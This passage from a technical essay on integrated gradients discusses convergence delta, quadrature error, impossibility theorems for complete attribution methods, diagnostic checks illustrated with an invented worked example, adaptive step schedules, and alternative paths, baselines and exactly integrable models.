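Liu and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that path integration worsens attributions in these settings while requiring about 20 times as much computation. Integrated gradients did worse than the plain gradient in seven of the twelve comparisons and better in five, including all four with Qwen. Against gradient × input, it did worse in six, about the same in five and better in one. For Gemma-3 4B on translation, it beat every other method in the paper.

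The result also depends on how the test removes tokens. When Liu and colleagues used padding embeddings instead of zero vectors, integrated gradients still did clearly worse than gradient × input for both Llama models, but the two methods scored within about 0.01 of each other for Qwen and Gemma. Almost all the gradient methods scored about the same for Gemma, so this version of the test can't separate them well on that model. The finding that integrated gradients does worse is therefore well supported for Llama and much less so for the other two families.

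Some of the poor results could come from quadrature error rather than from the path. The test used 20 right-endpoint steps from a zero baseline, a setting where normalization can make this rule very inaccurate, and the paper doesn't report δ.

Liu and colleagues also scored each token by the Euclidean norm of its attributions instead of the usual sum, so large attributions of opposite sign don't cancel. In the normalization example, the attributions of 7.45 and −6.45 sum to 1, but their norm is about 9.9. The norm could therefore magnify effects near the baseline. Repeating the test with summed scores and enough steps for a small δ would show how much of the disadvantage remains.

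### What completeness cannot reveal about nearby inputs

A more general objection applies even if the integral is exact. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who uses an attribution to predict how the model would respond to a small change in one feature. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would improve the chance of approval.

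Two functions of a single feature show the difficulty, with baseline 0 and input 1:

- A(x) = x, which rises steadily.
- B(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that, so it rises to 1.5 and then falls to 1.

The outputs of A and B both change from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Since there is only one feature, completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But increasing the feature slightly above its input value raises A's output and lowers B's. The attribution alone doesn't show this difference, but the gradient at the input does, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

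Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the small interval of feature values being considered, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

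Suppose a rule uses the attributions to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. If the rule recognizes every rising model at least 90% of the time, there are falling models that it recognizes at most 10% of the time. The two worst-case success rates can't add up to more than 100%, which a coin toss already achieves with 50% for each. The proof works like the pair A and B. For any local behaviour and any number, one can adjust a model with that behaviour at points away from the input until the attribution equals that number.

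Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small change in one feature, the plain gradient can be used to tell whether the output is sensitive to that feature, while methods that are both complete and linear can't do better than guessing. The theorem's attributions are all exact, so reducing δ doesn't help.

They also tested trained networks on eight datasets of tables and images, none of which contained text. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, were close to random guessing at identifying which direction to move a feature and whether the output is sensitive to it. Plain gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tables. But on images all the methods were about as good as guessing, so completeness was not the only obstacle there.

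### The defenders' reply

Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that the theorem concerns a question the method wasn't designed to answer. An attribution divides the change in the model's output from the baseline to the input among the features. For A and B that change is 1, and the attribution gives it correctly. Someone who wants to know what happens just beyond the input should use a gradient or, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, change the feature and run the model again.

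The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the worst case over a very broad class of models. Training might produce models regular enough for attributions to be informative. They concede that their theory doesn't rule this out, and that attribution methods correctly identify the behaviour of linear models.

Both points are sound, but the first one rules out some common uses. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, and a value near zero can hide effects that offset each other between the baseline and the input. Readers of a heat map make the same mistake when they assume that changing a word with a score near zero would not affect the model's output. Whether regularity from training helps is an empirical question,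 and the answer may differ between kinds of model.

Evidence from language models partly supports the defenders. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, removing the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest reduced the log-probability more than removing random tokens in all twelve combinations of model and task. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on stories, it fell by 1.71, compared with 0.35 for random tokens. Integrated gradients found tokens that mattered, even where a plain gradient found them better. In the study of altered texts described earlier, the detector became more accurate with more integration steps, so more accurate integration can make the scores more useful.

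The results for the weather model are also favourable. Lucatelli and colleagues removed input fields in order of their attributions, replacing each with its average, and the forecasts changed more than when they removed fields at random. To test whether the method simply gives higher attributions to fields with large values, they removed each field separately and compared the change in the forecast with the field's attribution and with the size of the input. The attributions predicted the changes better than input size did.

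They also replaced the trained weights with random ones. The random models' attributions resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's, so the scores depended on what the model had learned. A small δ cannot show this, because completeness holds for random weights too.

Gradient × input also did well in both kinds of test. Its scores needn't add up to the change in output, so a method can pass these tests without satisfying completeness.

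## Finding the cause of a large delta and reducing it

Adding steps, the usual response to a large delta, reduces quadrature error but wastes computation if the cause is a mismatched mask, active dropout or a layer that isn't a full cut. Six checks can distinguish these causes. The first two need only a few extra runs and catch mistakes that would make the later checks misleading.

1. Compare δ with F(x) − F(x′), and look at both outputs as well as the ratio. If the relative delta is huge but δ itself is small, the two outputs may simply be close together.
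2. Confirm that dropout is off and that the input and baseline use the same attention mask. To test for dropout, repeat the identical call, which should give the same δ. To test the masks, run the baseline once with its own mask and once with the input's. When the attributed layer is the embedding module, any difference between these two outputs goes straight into δ.
3. Double the number of steps and record both δ and the individual attributions. A δ that shrinks towards zero was quadrature error. One that settles at a nonzero value well above rounding error points to a bypass term.
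4. Plot g(α), the output along the path, at about 100 positions. This takes only forward passes. A jump in the curve shows where the integral is difficult. The left end matters too, because g(0) should equal F(x′). For a layer method, the plot has to substitute activations exactly as the attribution does, and then F(x′) − g(0) is the bypass term itself. If that gap is zero and δ still won't move, the likely causes are a jump too narrow for the current steps and rounding.
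5. Swap input and baseline, using a symmetric rule such as Gauss–Legendre. Quadrature error changes sign and keeps its size, so two deltas of different size mean that something else is involved.
6. Check that the chosen layer is a full cut. This comes last because it means tracing routes through the model's code. If the layer isn't a full cut, the user can move to one that is, or keep the layer and compare the attributions with F(x) − g(0), the total they should reach.

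Some methods, such as the path-weighted variants that Kamalov and colleagues studied, have a nonzero limit by design, so their δ has to be calculated using the method's own total.

The third check requires the attributions themselves because neither δ nor a ranking can replace them. In *XU-RS*, increasing the number of random samples left the ranking of tokens almost unchanged, with a median correlation of 0.995 when ordinary prompts were the baselines. But the attribution vectors still differed by 16% of their length, and the error in the total exceeded the paper's tolerance. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which credits routes through an image model, tested 8 to 512 steps. Its total was within 1% of the change in output from 8 steps onward, but the lists of top contributors took longer to settle, and overlapped by more than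 0.9 for most images at 64 steps.

Scores can fail to match for reasons other than a convergence delta. In a 2020 exchange from Captum's issue tracker, reproduced by Lightrun, a user expected scores of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.07 for the word "What" to add up to another score of 0.3861. A maintainer pointed to the layer normalization and dropout that follow BERT's embedding tables. Scores from before and after a normalization are computed along different paths, so only their totals over the whole text have to agree.

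### The checks on an invented example

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a text a logit of 4.5 and its baseline a logit of 1.0. The user attributes the change of 3.5 to the embedding module with the midpoint rule. Three words matter, and with the text's own attention mask the model computes

$$F = 0.5 + 5\,\sigma\big(400(x_1 - 0.3)\big) - 2\,\sigma\big(400(x_2 - 0.3)\big) + x_3,$$

where each feature goes from 0 to 1 and stands for one word. The third word always gets exactly 1. The other results are:

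| Steps | Word 1 | Word 2 | δ | Relative delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.41 | −0.57 | −1.65 | 47% |
| 100 | 4.30 | −1.72 | 0.08 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 4.99 | −2.00 | 0.49 | 14% |
| 400 | 5.00 | −2.00 | 0.50 | 14% |

At 50 steps, the error of 1.65 is large next to a change of 3.5, so the first check rules out a small denominator. The user then confirms that dropout is off but forgets about the masks.

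Doubling to 100 steps brings the relative δ to 2.3%, well within the 5% rule, but only because a quadrature error of −0.42 cancels most of a bypass term of 0.50. The first word's attribution is still 0.70 too low. Further doubling removes the quadrature error and leaves the bypass term, so δ grows again and settles at 0.50.

The plot of g(α) shows both causes. The output rises by almost 3 between α = 0.29 and α = 0.31, which explains why 50 steps were too few. It also starts at 0.5 instead of 1.0. If the real text has a logit of 4.4 under the baseline's mask, swapping the two texts with enough steps gives δ = 0.1 instead of −0.5, so quadrature can't be the cause of the remaining delta. The embedding module is a full cut only if both texts share a mask, so the last check also identifies the mask the user overlooked.

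With the text's mask for both runs, F(x′) is 0.5 and the change is 4.0. The relative delta is now 54% at 50 steps, 10.5% at 100, 0.15% at 200 and practically zero at 400. Only the total that the attributions should match has changed. The attributions stay the same because the software was already using the text's mask at every step.

That new total may not be the one the user wanted to explain. *XU-RS* reports this problem in pairs of prompts about fictional medical conditions, one with a test result and one without. To use the shorter prompt as a baseline, the researchers aligned its tokens with the longer prompt and ran it with that prompt's mask and positions. In one pair, adding the test result lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479 when both prompts ran normally. Relative to the prepared baseline, it raised uncertainty by 0.003, and the attributions summed to within about 0.00001 of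 this second figure. In the other three pairs, preparation shifted the difference by 0.20 to 0.54. The baseline is therefore worth running normally as well, even when δ is close to zero.

### Choosing the number of steps for each text

Texts differ so much in difficulty that any single setting is either too low for some or higher than most need. Michiels and colleagues report a similar spread for a gene-activity model, where the largest |δ| from ordinary integrated gradients was about 200,000 times the smallest. Part of that range probably comes from deltas that were near zero by chance.

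One can instead double the steps separately for each text. After each doubling, the program computes the relative delta, and also the distance between the new and old attribution vectors divided by the length of the new one. It stops when both are below a tolerance, say 5%, after two doublings in a row. The second doubling guards against a result that passes by luck, such as the 2.3% in the example. The program also needs an upper limit on the number of steps and should flag any text that reaches it.

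In the corrected example, the relative delta passes at 200 steps, but the attribution vector has changed by 14% since 100 steps. Both numbers pass at 400 and again at 800, where the program stops. The five runs take 1,550 steps in total. Because the number of steps doubles each time, the first four runs together take fewer steps than the last. Endpoint rules keep all their old points when the number of steps doubles. Using slightly different counts, such as 50, 101 and 203, tests new positions as well.

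Setting the number of points separately for each path can reduce the total. In *XU-RS*, giving extra points to only the five difficult baseline prompts took 28% of the points that using 2,048 points for each of the 128 prompts would have required. This figure counts only the final runs, not the work of identifying the difficult prompts.

Memory can limit the number of steps before running time does, because Captum copies the input once for every step. Its documentation suggests processing the copies in smaller batches, which takes longer but doesn't change the mathematics. Using fewer steps also saves memory but reduces accuracy.

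### Placing points where the gradient changes

In the corrected example, the integral is hard to approximate only near α = 0.3. If the user puts 40 midpoints between 0.25 and 0.35 and five on each side, the total is 4.000 with 50 points. Even with the roughly 100 forward passes needed for the plot that located the jump, this takes far less work than computing 400 gradients.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* automates this with a method called RiemannOpt. Let q(α) be the quantity to integrate for one feature. The left-endpoint rule treats q as constant between neighbouring points, so its error is at most about

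$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q'(\alpha_k)|\,(\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)^2.$$

RiemannOpt estimates the average of |q′| over all pixels from 200 images, with 128 evenly spaced points each. It then searches for the positions that minimize the bound and uses them for every later image. With many points, the best density is proportional to the square root of |q′|, so points are twice as close together where the gradient changes four times as fast. Because the method averages absolute values over features, it can also detect jumps that cancel in g(α).

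The tests used Inception-v3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 images. The relative delta for ordinary integrated gradients was:

| Points | Evenly spaced | RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% | 40.4% |
| 32 | 37.4% | 22.3% |
| 64 | 16.6% | 12.3% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

With 128 points the gain has disappeared, and neither version gets within 5%. The paper's headline figure, a fourfold reduction in points, comes from a variant whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image, where 16 chosen points did as well as 64 evenly spaced ones. The paper also reports improvements of up to 20% in insertion scores.

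RiemannOpt can reuse its positions because the gradient changed fastest at nearly the same α for every image, around 0.1, where a darkened picture becomes recognizable. The spikes that Makino and colleagues found in BERT and RoBERTa were at different positions for different texts, so using one schedule for all texts would probably help much less there.

Choosing the points separately for each input avoids this problem. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) chooses them in a first stage, which adds some delay. The method needed fewer steps than even spacing at every δ threshold tested. However, *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) reports that adaptive points made little difference to ordinary integrated gradients, although they helped its own variant, which gives more weight to the part of the path where the output changes. This may be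 because of the large, mutually cancelling gradients that Miglani and colleagues found on the flat part of the path. Moving points away from that part can reduce δ without making each attribution more accurate.

Adaptive quadrature estimates the error of the attributions directly. *Neural Network Path Optimization for Finding Transition States* (2026) uses a parallel version for paths between molecular structures. It divides the path into pieces and integrates each piece with seven points, then with three of those seven. The difference between the two results estimates the error and shows which pieces need refinement, without extra gradient evaluations. The integrand is a gradient vector and the error test uses its norm, so errors of opposite sign in different features would not cancel as they do in δ. The paper does not apply the method to attribution. The method would miss a spike that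 falls between all seven points, so δ would still be useful as a second check.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) divides the observed change in output at each step among the input features, as IDGI does. Its delta is therefore zero by construction, which is not a remedy in this sense.

### Changing the path or the baseline

If the straight path contains a jump, another path may avoid it, but the attributions will then answer a different question.

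Sanyal and Ren's Discretized Integrated Gradients keeps the baseline but curves the path to pass closer to the embeddings of real words. Starting from a word's embedding, it picks a similar word from the vocabulary and adjusts any coordinate of that word's embedding that falls outside the range between the original word and the baseline. It then repeats the process from the word it picked. The exact attributions still sum to F(x) − F(x′), so δ keeps its usual meaning.

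Increasing the number of steps, m, also changes the route, because each extra step adds another word to it. In a test on DistilBERT, δ rose as m increased. To reduce δ, Sanyal and Ren kept the route fixed and inserted a point halfway between each pair of neighbouring points. Doing this three times gave about eight times as many points and lowered the average relative delta from 4.9% to 1.9%. The explanations did not improve. Removing the highest-ranked words lowered the log-probability of the predicted label by 1.26 before the refinement and by 1.18 after it.

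Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, changes the total as well. The method moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. If x̄⁽ⁱ⁾ is the sentence with only word i masked, the scores for that word's coordinates j satisfy

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F\big(\bar x^{(i)}\big).$$

The scores of all the words generally do not sum to F(x) − F(x′). For the earlier product x₁x₂, with zeros as masks, they sum to 2 although the output changes by only 1. On a BERT sentiment classifier, Enguehard reports a delta of 4.82 with 50 steps, compared with 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients. This delta does not measure the accuracy of the integrals. The right test compares the sum of each word's scores with the change in output when only that word is masked.

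The equation also makes the integral unnecessary for word scores. Before Enguehard's final rescaling, a word's exact score is the drop in output when that word alone is masked, which takes one forward pass per word. You need integration only to divide the score among the word's coordinates. Integrating with 50 steps for each word takes 25 times as long as ordinary integrated gradients on a 25-word sentence, and processing 2,000 long film reviews with BERT took about five days.

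Sequential Integrated Gradients did better than ordinary integrated gradients on most of Enguehard's tests. The tests probably favour it, because they remove highly ranked words and measure the effect, which is close to what the method itself computes. A smaller delta doesn't necessarily mean better attributions. In the same experiments, going from 50 to 250 steps cut the delta of ordinary integrated gradients from 0.304 to 0.055 but barely changed its log-probability score, from −0.981 to −0.999 (lower is better).

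Changing only the baseline adds no computation. Replacing a zero baseline with mask or padding tokens, or with a related prompt, can avoid the sharp change that normalization produces near zero. For four closely matched pairs of prompts, *XU-RS* reduced the gap to 0.00001 or less using ordinary integrated gradients with enough integration points. But when the baseline is a related prompt, the attributions explain only how the output differs from the output for that prompt.

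### Explaining a logit

Explaining a logit instead of a probability removes the steepness that the final softmax can add, and it requires no extra computation. It does not remove any jumps that arise earlier in the network.

Explaining a logit instead of a probability changes the units of the attributions. A rise in probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4 to the log-odds, and a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, so the two count almost equally on a logit scale. On the probability scale, the first rise is ten times as large as the second. Explaining the difference between two logits, such as positive minus negative, also avoids the softmax and ignores any rise that all the logits share.

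### Models with an exact integral

The integral can be computed exactly if a network consists only of linear operations and piecewise linear ones such as ReLU. The path then crosses a finite number of regions, and the gradient is constant within each. ExactLine, from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), finds the boundaries, so the exact integral is a sum of the regions' gradients, each weighted by the length of the path in that region. This takes about 14,000 gradients per image for large models, according to the RiemannOpt paper. ExactLine's inventors therefore suggest running it on a test set to learn how many ordinary steps are enough. They also found that the trapezoid rule needed 20–40% fewer points on average than the endpoint rules, although it was less accurate for some images in every model. ExactLine doesn't work for transformers because layer normalization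 and attention aren't piecewise linear.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, reduce the work to one gradient. They consider networks whose output scales with the input, so that F(αx) = αF(x) for every α ≥ 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to feature i and dividing by α shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. It is therefore constant along the whole path from a zero baseline, and

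$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Matrix multiplications, convolutions, ReLU, residual connections, and average and max pooling all scale in this way. Bias terms do not, because they add the same amount whatever the size of the input. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers without bias terms. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five most likely, fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for a version of ResNet-50. In these networks, input times gradient differed from numerically integrated gradients by at most 1.2% on average, compared with 79% to 98% in the ordinary versions.

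The user has to train such a model from the start and accept a zero baseline. Removing the biases also isn't enough for a transformer, because layer normalization discards the scale of its input while the residual connection around the block keeps it. Scaling the input therefore changes their sum, but not proportionally, and the gradient changes along the path. Llama-type models fall outside the class for this reason, even though they have no bias terms. The softmax in attention would also exclude them.

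The polynomial graph networks of Feng and colleagues allow any baseline. Their accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary graph network's on all five datasets, and slightly higher on one. Training sometimes took more epochs, up to 800 instead of 100. The guarantee covers logits but not probabilities. The number of points also doubles with every block, so a network with 12 blocks would need 2,048 points.
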